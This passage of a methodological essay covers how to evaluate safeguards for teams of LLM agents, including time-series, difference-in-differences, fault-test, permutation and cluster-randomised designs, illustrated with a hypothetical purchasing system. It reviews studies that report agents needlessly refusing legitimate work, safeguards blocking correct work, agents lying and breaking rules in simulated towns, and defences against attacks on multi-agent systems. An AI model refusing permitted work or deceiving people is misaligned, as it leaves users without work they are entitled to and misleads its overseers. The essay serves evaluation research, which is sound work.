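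Published guidance on the number of time points needed can be misleading here. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, finds that 20 time points are enough to detect a 30% change in level with 80% probability when ρ is 0.5, and that results from 10 are unreliable. But the simulated series vary randomly by about 10% of their starting level, whereas a random count that averages 5 varies by about 45%.

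If wrongful payments averaged 5 a week, the company would need nearly 40 weeks of data on each side of the rule to narrow the interval to ±2, and few agent systems will run for 80 weeks on the same model. Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that older data can also make the estimate worse if the trend has since changed. Counting by day would add time points but no more wrongful payments.

### Seventeen events in the record of self-driving cars

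Even with a well-estimated trend, the analyst must assume that nothing else changed when the safeguard was introduced. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, show how difficult it can be to link a change to a dated event. They studied 75 self-driving car incidents reported in the media over more than ten years, not incidents involving teams of language-model agents.

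One study predicted whether each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and companies' decisions to suspend testing, would raise or lower the number of reported incidents. It then compared the six months before each event with the six months after. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Expected effect | Incidents fell | No clear change | Incidents rose | Events |
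|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Rise | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Only 6 of the 17 predictions had the right direction. If the predictions had been unrelated to the results, about 7 would have been right by chance.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the mismatches to companies' rapid responses. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, and the company suspended testing within nine days. Both events are among the 17. Because they fall in the same month, the analysis gives them the same effect, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, and can't show whether the crash, the suspension or something else caused it.

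This explanation is plausible for Uber, but an average six-month period also contains only three or four incidents, so one or two more or fewer could change the direction of an effect. The lack of significant results is therefore not evidence that the events had no effect.

The choice of data can also change the result. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, the number of incidents in the media database rose because the suspension attracted attention. But in the collision reports that California requires from every company testing such cars, Cruise's collisions dropped from 6–8 a month to almost none. The suspension prevented collisions by taking the cars off the road, so the drop doesn't show how safe they were per mile.

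A significant result can also be doubtful. In a parallel analysis of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues find that incidents fell sharply relative to expectations after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, and they credit platform rules. But in their own analysis of turning points, the low period starts in July, before the policy, and they label part of it "COVID-era suppression". The database also had only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time.

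The purchasing company can learn how unusual its result is by repeating the calculation with other start dates. If similar drops appear around several Mondays when nothing changed, a drop around the Monday the approval rule took effect is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

### Comparing with a deployment that has no safeguard

Suppose a sister company runs the same purchasing system with its own supplier file and never adopts the approval rule. Its wrongful payments fall from an average of 8 a week to 5 over the same 24 weeks. The company with the rule went from 6.625 to 3.625. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group:

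(3.625 − 6.625) − (5 − 8) = −3 − (−3) = 0

Comparing the two companies rules out explanations that would affect both equally, such as a model upgrade by their shared vendor or a new check by their bank, but not those specific to the first company, such as an extra clean-up of its supplier file.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. Permanent differences between the groups don't matter. An interrupted time series with a control group needs many measurements but lets the two groups have different trends before the safeguard is introduced, as *The use of segmented regression for evaluation of an interrupted time series* notes.

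Whether trends are parallel can depend on whether changes are measured in absolute numbers or percentages. If the sister company's wrongful payments had fallen from 13.25 a week to 7.25, both companies would have seen a 45% fall. But the sister company's payments would have fallen by 6 a week and the first company's by only 3, so in absolute numbers the rule would appear to have caused 3 extra wrongful payments a week. The company should choose between absolute and percentage changes in advance, and use rates if the two companies handle different numbers of orders.

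In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) simulated an intervention that coincided with another event affecting both the treated and control groups. Without the control group, the estimate was off by about half the true effect. Including the control series as a variable in the regression was no better. Subtracting the control series from the treated series and analysing the difference removed nearly all the bias. Adding a flexible curve for time also helped when the two trends were not parallel, although strong autocorrelation still made the uncertainty intervals too narrow.

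They also tested whether an analyst would notice that trends were not parallel. With 24 time points, a standard test on the period before the intervention detected this 80% of the time in steady data but only about 25% of the time in noisier data. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the trends were parallel when the incident record is short and noisy. No test can check whether the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards without the intervention.

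Manca and colleagues also assume that the outcome did not determine which group got the intervention. This assumption fails if the first company adopted the rule because it had a terrible week, since its results would probably have improved anyway through regression to the mean. The two systems must also be separate, since a shared supplier file would let the rule affect both companies.

Reporting more than one comparison group helps when several are available. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* evaluates a reform that applied only to England. It uses Scotland as the main comparison because the earlier data were more stable there than in Wales, and gives the results for Wales in an appendix.

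### Checking an outcome the safeguard should not affect

If the company has no sister company to compare with, it can look at another kind of error in its own records. Suppose agents sometimes order the wrong product. The approving agent sees only the payee, the amount and the invoice number, so the approval rule should not prevent these mistakes. If orders for the wrong product also fall by 45%, the likely cause is something broader, such as a better model, easier orders or staff who have stopped looking for errors. These explanations become less likely if wrongful payments fall while orders for the wrong product stay level.

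The second outcome has to respond to the same outside changes as the first. Orders for the wrong product would become less common if the model improved generally, but they would not be affected by the bank's new check on account names, which applies only to payments. The safeguard also must not affect the second outcome indirectly, for example if agents rush their orders because approvals take up their time.

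Zhang and Esposito's comparison of interview complaints with other technical complaints at micro1 worked in a similar way.

### Introducing the safeguard at different dates

If three purchasing teams have separate queues and supplier files, the company can introduce the rule in week 12 for the first, week 20 for the second and week 28 for the third. One outside event could explain a drop in week 12, but it would take three such events to explain a drop in each team at its own start date. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list staggered introduction as one way to deal with unmeasured confounders.

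Managers may introduce the rule first in the team that has just had the most wrongful payments, then choose each later team the same way. Wrongful payments would then tend to fall after each introduction because of regression to the mean, even if the rule had no effect. Managers may also train each team's staff when its rule begins, so the effects of training and approval could not be separated in any of the three teams. Choosing the order at random would solve the first problem but not the second.

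Comparing teams can also mislead when the effect grows over time. Suppose reviewers in the first team keep finding and correcting errors in its supplier file, so the rule is still reducing that team's wrongful payments when the second team starts in week 20. Comparing the second team with the first would then understate the rule's effect. The third team has not started yet, so using it as the comparison would avoid this problem.

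### Withdrawing and reinstating the safeguard

The company could also switch the rule off for a while and then on again. If wrongful payments go from 5 a week to 2, back to 5 and down to 2 again, neither a steady trend nor a single outside event can explain the pattern. This evidence is persuasive when the rule's effect ends as soon as the rule is switched off.

If agents have memory, a rule's effect may continue after the rule is withdrawn. Suppose reviewers corrected 40 wrong entries in the supplier file while the rule was in force, and agents add 2 new wrong entries a week without it. The file would take 20 weeks to get as bad as before. Agents may also have written notes telling each other to double-check certain suppliers. So if wrongful payments stay at 2 during a four-week withdrawal, the rule may have had a lasting effect or none at all.

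Restoring an old copy of the supplier file would separate these possibilities, but it would also bring back account numbers that the company knows are false. The company should do this only in a test copy of the system that can't send real money.

Withdrawal is also hard to justify when good evidence shows that the safeguard works. If the rule prevents three wrongful payments a week, removing it for four weeks would allow about 12. Some of the harm would fall on suppliers who get paid late and never agreed to take part. A withdrawal is easier to defend when the evidence is uncertain and the harm is small and reversible. For instance, the company could suspend approval only for payments under $100, promise to compensate suppliers, and end the test if wrongful payments reach a preset number. It should not remove protection against payments to sanctioned firms or leaks of personal data, because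 neither can be undone.

### Running the safeguard in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the safeguard logs each action it would have blocked but lets it go ahead. The purchasing company could run its approval rule this way for a few weeks before enforcing it. Suppose the approving agent would have refused 6 payments a week, of which 3 turn out to be wrongful and 3 correct. Because all 6 go through, the company can see which refusals would have been right and which would have been false alarms. It often couldn't tell if it had blocked the payments.

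Testing a new safeguard in shadow mode doesn't expose anyone to more risk than before. If shadow mode replaces a safeguard that was already blocking payments, however, it removes that protection. Even with a new safeguard, the company has to decide what to do when the log shows a serious problem in time to stop it. It could block the most dangerous payments from the start and use shadow mode for the others.

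The main weakness is that the refusals are only logged, so no one has a chance to react to them. Suppose the approving agent would refuse 60% of wrongful payments. Based on the log, we would expect the rule to stop 3 of the 5 each week. But once the rule is in force, the paying agent may try again after a refusal. If it makes up to three attempts and the approving agent judges each one independently, the chance that all three are refused is 0.6³, or about 22%, and the rule will stop only about 1 in 5.

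Shadow mode can also overstate how many payments the safeguard would block. If a false account number leads to ten payments, the log shows ten payments to block. In service, the first refusal might lead someone to correct the account number, so the other nine would go to the right account. Shadow mode also misses delays, the extra work of handling refusals, and any tendency for paying agents or staff to become careless once they rely on a reviewer.

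### Deliberate fault tests

A company can test directly whether a safeguard responds to a particular fault by recreating the fault. It first restores the original conditions without the safeguard and confirms that the failure recurs, then repeats the test with the safeguard on. Without the first step, a test without a failure may only mean that the fault is gone, as in three of the tasks that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated.

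For the purchasing agents, the test could use a copy of the system with a dummy bank account. A tester sends the old forged email, checks that an agent changes the supplier's bank details and pays the false account, and then checks whether the approving agent refuses the same payment. The tester should also submit correct payments, because a safeguard that refused every payment would pass a test containing only faulty ones.

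*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) covers 147 incidents on a live platform where AI agents write, test and repair software. The paper calls a diagnosis confirmed only if undoing the fix brought the failure back. When the team adds a guard after an incident, it puts the original fault back and requires the guard to detect it. The team deleted two guards because no fault it introduced could trigger them.

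One guard was meant to stop stuck agents. After each round of repairs, it checked whether the reported problem had changed, but for some failures it compared only the name of the failed test. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the guard stopped every such repair in the third round. In one run, the number of working components fell from six to three. The team corrected the guard and replayed two old cases. The corrected guard let an agent that was making progress continue and still stopped one that was stuck. When the team undid the correction, the guard again stopped the agent that was making progress.

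Shaikh and colleagues found twelve incidents in which safeguards blocked correct work. In the most wasteful one, an agent took 107 turns without an accepted change because the safeguard blocked it from reading the file that contained the defect. Every time the platform starts, it now tests 13 of its checks on work known to be correct, and startup fails if any check rejects that work. An evaluation that counted only harmful actions would miss this kind of damage.

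The team also tested its diagnoses by making predictions. For one incident, it used its explanation to predict the value a failing test would produce in the next run, and that value then appeared three times. This is stronger evidence than a fit to a past failure, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. Several other diagnoses were wrong. For example, the team suspected that the platform could not retry a failed step, but it had a retry mechanism, which had already run twice in the case they were studying.

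The purchasing company could do the same with duplicate payments. If it thinks they happen when an agent crashes after paying an invoice but before saving the confirmation, it can predict which invoices will be paid twice after the next crash and stop the second payments before they leave the bank.

The platform also removes some safeguards in live use. Its mode for components too large for the normal process skips several stages of checking. Problems then appeared that had not surfaced before, such as an oversized component that nothing had stopped from entering the system. In another case, a later check rejected finished work because it required a record that only a skipped stage could produce. This shows that the safeguards depended on each other, not that the skipped stage had been preventing harm. Runs in this mode were also the first to produce a working preview of the software. As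 Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, the two modes handled different work, so their results can't be compared directly.

A fault test shows that a safeguard works on a known fault under test conditions. How much harm the safeguard prevents in service also depends on how often the fault occurs, how much damage it does, and what new problems the safeguard creates. If the approving agent refuses the forged-email payment in all ten tests, it could still approve up to 26% of such payments, at 95% confidence.

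Shaikh and colleagues make the same distinction in their own results. For one type of failure, the platform used to send five components for repair when only two were at fault, and after a change it sent only those two. They report this as an observation on a system that was also changing for other reasons, and warn against treating any of their before-and-after results as estimates of effect size.

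## Controlled comparisons in test copies of the system

A fault test shows whether a safeguard responds to one known fault. A company can find out how the safeguard changes the whole system's work by running copies of the system with and without it, from the same starting point and on the same tasks. A live deployment can't show what would have happened from that starting point without the safeguard.

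### Copying the system and its starting state

For the approval rule, the purchasing company would:

1. save the supplier file, the agents' memories, the order queue and the budget as they stood at one moment
2. replace the bank and outgoing email with dummies, so that the copies can't pay or contact anyone
3. settle the tasks, the outcomes, the length of a run and the number of runs
4. restore the saved state before each run
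5. let chance decide which runs have the rule and in what order they take place
6. score the results without knowing which runs had the rule
7. compare the results run by run.

Restoring the saved state between runs matters because each run changes the system. If reviewers correct a dozen entries in the supplier file during a run with the rule, and the next run without the rule starts with the corrected file, the rule will look less effective than it is.

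Every copy also needs the same model version, tasks, tools and permissions. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes this easier. Users list every agent, tool, model and link between agents in a written specification, and the software rejects any tool or handover that is not on the list. They can then change one item and rerun the system with everything else on the list unchanged. In the demonstration, a team of trip-planning agents works with fixed timetables and fares, so the tools always return the same answers. Augé and colleagues argue that any difference between versions then comes from the item that changed. That holds only on average over repeated runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

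The compute budget is harder to hold fixed because the approval rule adds model calls. A company that only wants to decide whether to have the rule can count the extra calls as part of it. If the company wants to know whether a second agent is necessary, it needs another condition in which the paying agent uses the same number of calls to recheck its own payments. If rechecking works just as well, the company doesn't need the second agent.

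A result from only one saved state might not hold for other days, because the supplier file may have been unusually clean that day. The company could save the state on six different Mondays and, from each one, run one copy with the rule and one without it.

### Random order, blind scoring and lost work

Suppose the company does all the runs without the rule one week and all the runs with it the next. If the vendor changes the model over the weekend, that change is a confounder. Running the copies in pairs and tossing a coin to decide which goes first makes such a change unlikely to favour one condition.

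The agents make only about 5 wrongful payments in an ordinary week, so the company might add forged emails and duplicate invoices to the test orders. These cause more errors, so the company needs fewer runs to detect a difference, but the error rate no longer resembles that of the live system.

Staff can score the payments by comparing the dummy bank's records with a list of correct payees and amounts that they drew up in advance. A safeguard that stopped every payment would do very well on this measure, so the company also has to count the correct payments that the rule refused or delayed, the orders the agents gave up on, and the cost.

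*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured both harm and lost work for a single coding agent. AgentGuard gives the agent written rules derived from earlier failures and loads only those relevant to the current instruction. The 100 test tasks were not used to write the rules, and each included one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without. Each attempt began in a fresh copy of the same code repository, with the same tools, permissions and computing resources.

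| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent took an abnormal action, such as editing unrelated files | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Agent handled the troublesome step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work that was possible | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to 3.0) |
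| Agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (12.7 to 26.7) |
| Agent succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |

The rules prevented many abnormal actions and raised the cost per run by only 2.5%, but they made the agent give up on legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs. The test can't support Dai and Wang's conclusion that AgentGuard preserves legitimate work. They base it on the fall from 49% to 42% not being statistically significant, but the interval includes a loss of 17 points. A company that would tolerate a loss of at most 5 points should set that limit beforehand and require the whole interval to stay within it.

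Three reviewers scored all 600 runs. They could tell which runs had the rules, because the rules appeared in the records. They agreed closely (κ = 0.87), but reviewers who expect the same result can share a bias. Bias is unlikely to explain a fall of 42 points, although it could matter for the smaller differences.

Every task used the same repository and included a troublesome step, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work.

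### Why the run is the unit of replication

Suppose the purchasing company does three runs without the rule and three with it, each of 500 orders. The runs without the rule produce 4, 5 and 21 wrongful payments, and the runs with it produce 4, 6 and 5. The totals are 30 and 15, each out of 1,500 orders. A standard test that treats every order as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time.

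But the whole difference comes from a single run, in which an agent entered a false account number on the first day and the other agents kept paying it. The company has seen this accident once in six runs, which is very little evidence of whether the rule prevents it.

The design effect measures how much information a sample loses when observations from the same run resemble each other. If m is the number of observations in each run and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two observations from the same run, then

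design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With 500 orders in a run and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or 5.99, so the run is about as informative as 83 independent orders. If ρ stayed the same, extending the run to 2,000 orders would raise the effective sample size only to about 95, and no single run could exceed 1/ρ, or 100. Four separate runs of 500 orders would provide about 334. Adding runs is therefore usually better than lengthening them.

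Estimates of ρ from a few runs are very imprecise. A simpler approach is to reduce each run to one number, such as its count of wrongful payments, and compare those numbers. Dai and Wang similarly treated their 100 tasks, rather than the 300 runs in each condition, as the independent units.

### Exact permutation tests

An exact permutation test compares runs without assuming anything about how their results vary. If the rule has no effect, each run would have produced the same result with or without it, and only chance decided which runs had the rule. The analyst lists every way of dividing the runs into two groups of the same sizes as the actual groups and calculates the difference between the group averages for each. The two-sided p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

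Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. In the purchasing example, 18 of these give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 18/20, or 0.90. The test that treated orders as independent gave 0.02 for the same data.

The number of runs also sets a lower limit on the p-value. Even if every run without the rule is worse than every run with it, the real division of the runs and its mirror image both count towards the p-value. Three runs in each condition can be divided in 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and no result can pass the usual 5% threshold. With four runs in each, the limit is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.008.

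Pairing changes these limits. If the company runs one copy with the rule and one without it from each saved state, the test can swap labels only within a pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Six pairs lower it to about 0.03, so the company needs six Mondays instead of five.

These are the minimum numbers of runs that can produce a significant result. If results vary a lot from run to run, the company will need more.

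### Separating interaction from extra computation

Zheng and colleagues used run-level tests to find out whether interaction changes agents in ways unrelated to their task. In each run, eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, considered how to divide a budget. Each agent had one of two private briefs. In one condition, the agents were in two groups and talked in pairs within their own group for 30 rounds. In the other, they had the same briefs but never talked.

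Before and after each run, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up how far each agent's scores on five traits had moved, then averaged this drift over the eight agents to get one number per run. They compared 8 runs with interaction to 5 without, in each of two scenarios. Agents that interacted drifted 0.917 points more in a scenario about a community grant (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 points more in one about workforce training and automation (p = 0.0039). Both differences are about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of 8 and 5, and in the grant scenario only the real division gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/1,287.

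The agents that talked had also generated much more text and stored more of it in memory. To separate these effects, the researchers added five runs per scenario in which each agent reasoned alone, with the same planned number of model calls. The solo agents drifted 0.688 and 0.713 further than agents with only a brief, roughly three-quarters of the original difference. Agents that talked drifted only 0.230 and 0.200 further than the solo agents, and neither difference was significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392).

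Most of the drift occurred without any conversation. The 95% intervals for the effect of conversation are −0.028 to 0.484 and −0.100 to 0.514, so the effect could be sizeable or zero. The comparison is also a little rough, because the earlier runs had no saved token counts and the researchers could match only the number of calls.

The paper's title, which refers to social interaction breaking independence, also goes further than the drift result supports. A change in the agents' average answers does not show that agents in the same run have become more alike. Estimates of the intraclass correlation, which measures that similarity, ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the highest came from agents that never talked to each other. That estimate gives a design effect of about 1.9, which would make 40 agents equivalent to 21, but it rests on only five runs and could easily be chance. The run is still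 the right unit of analysis, because the researchers assigned whole runs to conditions and agents that talk can influence each other.

The study also shows that too few runs can make it impossible to reach statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. In an exploratory comparison with three runs per condition, the researchers turned off the software that summarises conversations for the agents' memory. Drift in the grant scenario was then 1.708 higher than for agents with no brief and no conversation, but the p-value was 0.10, the lowest possible with so few runs.

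A secondary comparison covers five more models, but it may have used different versions of DeepSeek-V3 with and without interaction. The model appears as "deepseek-chat" in the records of the runs with interaction and as "deepseek-v4-flash" in those without it. Zheng and colleagues disclose this and do not claim that both conditions used the same version. The difference between the two conditions for DeepSeek could therefore come from the model version. All five models drifted further with interaction when the researchers averaged the two scenarios (one-sided p = 0.031). Without DeepSeek, the result would be four out of four, with a p-value of 0.063.

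### Four designs compared

Published comparisons vary widely in how many independent runs they include and in how much changes between conditions. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared teams of five agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents on different vendors' models for 15 days. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-layer safeguard on six benchmarks. The table compares these with the AgentGuard test.

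| Study | Runs per condition | What stayed the same | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui | 25 in a group discussion; 20 to 25 in a code review | Model version, agents' personas and tasks | Hidden coordination, as set up here, changed how agents wrote |
| Akkil and colleagues | Several, with figures from one representative run | Town, roles, rules, starting resources and tools | The same start can lead to very different outcomes; no ranking of models |
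| Dai and Wang | 300: 100 tasks, three times each | Model, repository, tools, permissions and computing resources | Written rules reduced abnormal actions by one agent on tasks with a planted problem |
| Kachuee and colleagues | Benchmark cases are the units, repeated with three agent models | Agent model and benchmark cases within each comparison | The safeguard as a whole reduced successful attacks of the kinds tested |

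*Hidden and visible orchestrators*

Fukui's study has the most independent runs of a whole group of agents. It tested each of the three team structures with minimal and with extensive ethical instructions, for six conditions in total. In the main task, the agents spent 15 turns responding to increasingly coercive demands from a fictional housing facility. The outcome was an index Fukui calls dissociation, which rises when agents write more private monologue and use more protective words, and falls when they use more sexual words. With extensive instructions, the index was 0.975 standard deviations higher under a hidden orchestrator than under a visible leader (95% interval 0.481 to 1.548).

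Fukui attributes this to visibility, but the two coordinators differed in other ways too. The leader shared summaries under its own name, whereas the orchestrator's edits reached the team as policy updates. The orchestrator's instructions also stated that the others could not directly see its statements, which gave it an obvious reason to speak less and write more privately. Those instructions can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary team members also wrote more private monologue under the orchestrator (11% of their actions) than under a visible leader (5%). A cleaner test would give both coordinators the same powers and way of communicating, and vary only whether the team knew about them.

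It is also unclear what the index measures. Nobody checked the keywords systematically against human judgement, which Fukui calls the study's most serious limitation of this kind. Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the discussion data but before analysing the data. This protects the main comparison fairly well, but not the comparisons between individual agents, which were exploratory.

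In the code review, all 125 teams that received a document with three planted errors found at least one, according to keyword matching. But all 60 teams that received a clean document also used at least one of the keywords. Teams with planted errors used nearly twice as many keywords, so they probably noticed the errors. Fukui concludes that tests of output would miss the changes seen in the discussion, but a test that every team passes can't show whether hidden orchestration affected the quality of the reviews.

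*Five simulated towns*

In Emergence World, all ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town and the Gemini 3 Flash town. None survived in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns, and three survived in a town that mixed the four models. Akkil and colleagues report that the overall pattern was consistent when they repeated each set-up, so the contrast between full survival and extinction is unlikely to be luck. To judge smaller differences, readers would need the results of every run. An exact permutation test comparing two conditions with one run each always gives p = 1, because swapping the labels produces an equally large difference.

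Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that their neighbours in the mixed town restrained them. The rates come from thousands of actions but only one reported run of each town, and the mixed town had just three Grok agents. The all-Grok town also died out within four days, so the rates cover different periods. Akkil and colleagues describe such observations as illustrations, not causal claims.

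The results are a good reason to measure several kinds of harm. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had the most confirmed lies, including 18 cases in which agents claimed to be poor while holding credits. The researchers used a language model to flag possible lies, then checked the flags against the town's records. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of the 28 flagged lies, found that seven were not lies, and couldn't verify the other nine. Using a language model's flags without checking them could therefore badly distort a comparison between conditions.

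*A safeguard with several parts*

MAS-Guard combines checks inside individual agents, fixed rules about which agents may contact each other, and a language model that judges whether a message suits an agent's role. The researchers tested it on six benchmarks, four of which involved several agents. It cut the overall share of successful attacks by between 71.5% and 86.3%, depending on the agent model. Another model wrote the safeguard's settings using documentation and practice examples from the same benchmarks. The test cases were separate from the practice examples, but the reduction may be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

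Kachuee and colleagues also measured performance on harmless tasks. The safeguard passed if its success rate was no lower than the bottom of the 95% interval for the unguarded agents. A smaller test makes this criterion easier to meet because the interval is wider. If unguarded agents complete 80 of 100 tasks, the interval starts at about 71%, so a safeguard that lowered the rate to 72% would pass. If they complete 800 of 1,000, the interval starts at about 77% and the same safeguard would fail. Evaluators can avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on the acceptable loss and calculating an interval for the difference between guarded and unguarded agents.

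A component test measures how much each part of the safeguard contributes by comparing the full safeguard with versions that each lack one part. Its results can mislead when the parts overlap. Suppose the purchasing company has both the approval rule and a check that the payee's name matches the account, and each would stop the same 8 out of 10 forged payments. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both lets all 10 through. To detect the overlap, the company has to test all four combinations of the two parts. With three parts, it would have to test eight combinations, each with enough runs of its own.

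### Why replaying old records is not enough

Running many copies is expensive, so a company can instead use the records it already has of its past work. MAS-Lab, for example, can replay recorded traces, which are step-by-step logs of what a system did. The purchasing company could feed last month's payments to an approving agent and count how many it refuses. This is a reasonable test of the agent's judgement in the recorded situations, but it can't show what would have happened after a refusal.

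Suppose the record shows that one agent paid $8,000 to a false account on Tuesday, and another agent cancelled an order on Wednesday because the shared budget had run out. If the approving agent had refused Tuesday's payment, the order could have gone ahead. The record contains no payment for that order, so a replay can't show whether the payment would have been correct.

As with shadow mode, the record also leaves out how the first agent would have reacted to a refusal. That reaction could have changed the messages the other agents received and the entries they read in the supplier file. If the refusal comes at step 5 of a 20-step record, the safeguard would have changed the remaining 15 steps. Those steps therefore lead to the wrong outcome, but the analysis has no outcome without them.

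The company can make better use of past work by restoring the whole system to its state just before the refusal and letting the agents continue, several times with the safeguard and several times without it. To do this, it needs a saved copy of the files, memories and queues, not just a log of messages. It should also restart from moments when a payment was correct, to see how much good work the safeguard disrupts.

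### From test copies to live work

Augé and colleagues argue that behaviour in experiments is rarely reliable evidence of behaviour in production, partly because teams usually rebuild much of the system before deploying it. Using the same specification in both settings removes that problem, but the work and the people can still differ.

If the test differs from live use only in its mix of errors, the company can adjust for the difference. Suppose the approval rule stops 60% of payments to forged accounts and 10% of duplicate payments. In a test with equal numbers of each, it stops 35% of wrongful payments. In the live records, false changes of bank details led to 6 of 20 wrongful payments. If the other 14 were duplicates, the rule would stop 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 14 = 5 of the 20, or 25%. This calculation requires separate test results for each kind of error, and it assumes that a planted forgery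 is about as hard to spot as a real one.

A test can also be too short. The difference in the number of crimes between the simulated towns grew over several days, so a one-hour test would have missed most of it. Agents in a live purchasing system may have months of notes in memory, so a copy that starts with empty memories leaves out any errors that have built up there.

Results may not carry over to a new model either. Zheng and colleagues repeated their main comparison on several other models, comparing 8 runs with 5 in each scenario. Interaction increased drift by 1.645 and 1.289 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.112 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1-mini. A company that upgrades its agents to a new model should therefore repeat at least part of the test.

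People are the hardest part of the system to copy. Dummy suppliers don't complain about late payments, and planted forgeries don't improve after the first few fail. Clerks who would normally correct the agents may be absent, or may pay closer attention because they know they are in a test.

The company can check how realistic its copy is by running it without the rule on the orders from a past week. If the live agents made 5 wrongful payments that week and repeated runs of the copy average 15, the copy lacks something important, perhaps a clerk who used to catch mistakes. An average near 5 would suggest that the copy is realistic without the rule, but it would not show how staff, suppliers and fraudsters will respond to the rule, because they have not yet had to deal with it.

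## Randomised comparisons in live service

A live trial randomly assigns some real work to get the safeguard and leaves the rest without it. The trial includes the staff, suppliers and fraudsters that a test copy lacks, so it can measure how the safeguard performs under the conditions managers care about. But agents in a deployment affect one another, which makes it hard to keep protected work separate from unprotected work.

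### Choosing what to randomise

The purchasing company could randomise by order, user, team of agents or block of time. Orders are the most numerous, at 500 a week, but they all pass through the same six agents and the same supplier file.

Chatbot trials often randomise by user, because each person has a separate conversation. Li assumes in analysing such trials that different users' conversations are independent, and notes that this fails if users learn from each other or if the model's replies to one user depend on its conversations with others. Agents with a shared memory have this second kind of dependence. If two members of staff order from the same supplier, both depend on the same entry in the shared file.

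Randomising suppliers would suit the purchasing company better, because each supplier's entry would then belong to only one condition. The orders would still share a budget and the agents' time. Assigning whole teams, or switching the entire system on and off, contains the effects of this sharing too, but leaves the company with far fewer independent assignments.

### How shared memory biases an order-level trial

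Suppose one false account number gets into the supplier file each week, and the agents use it for five payments before the supplier complains and a clerk corrects it. That makes 5 wrongful payments in 500 orders, or 1%. Suppose also that the approving agent always spots the false number and corrects the file. If every order needed approval, there would be no wrongful payments.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each order needs approval. The first payment to the false account goes out if it is unprotected, which has a chance of 1/2. The second goes out only if the first two are both unprotected, because a review of the first would have corrected the file. The expected number of wrongful payments is therefore

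1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 0.97 a week.

All of them fall among the 250 unprotected orders, so the measured rate is 0.39% without approval and 0% with it. The company would conclude that extending the rule to every order prevents about 2 wrongful payments a week, when it actually prevents 5. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

The bias can also make the effect look too large. Suppose all 5 wrongful payments come from forged invoices, and a fraudster whose invoice is refused resends it until it is paid. During the trial, every forged invoice eventually ends up among the unprotected orders. The rate there rises to about 2%, against 0% for protected orders, so the trial's estimate is double the true effect of 1 percentage point.

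### Assigning whole teams

Cluster randomisation assigns groups of units together. A company with many purchasing teams could do it in four steps:

1. identify teams that share no supplier file, memory, budget or reviewers
2. let chance decide which half of the teams get the approval rule
3. run all the teams over the same weeks
4. calculate one error rate for each team and compare the two sets of rates.

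The first step is the hardest, because few groups are completely separate. LinkedIn faces this problem when it tests new ways of ranking posts. Creators respond to feedback from viewers, so a creator whose viewers see a mixture of the old and new rankings doesn't show the full effect of either. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026), who both work at LinkedIn, describe how the company groups viewers around the creators they interact with most.

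With an earlier version of the method, about 30% of creators' interactions were with viewers in the opposite condition. Su and Yan tried dropping every creator for whom this share exceeded 20%. This removed 85% of the creators but lowered the overall share only from 30.0% to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers still interacted with the remaining ones. Removing the creators with the highest shares a few at a time, and reassigning their viewers after each round, brought the overall share below 10%. Some bias remains. The creators left in the sample are also not typical, so Su and Yan reweight the results to estimate the effect on all creators.

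The six purchasing agents form a single cluster. The company could split them into two teams of three with separate supplier files, but with only one team in each condition, it could not tell the rule's effect from an ordinary difference between teams.

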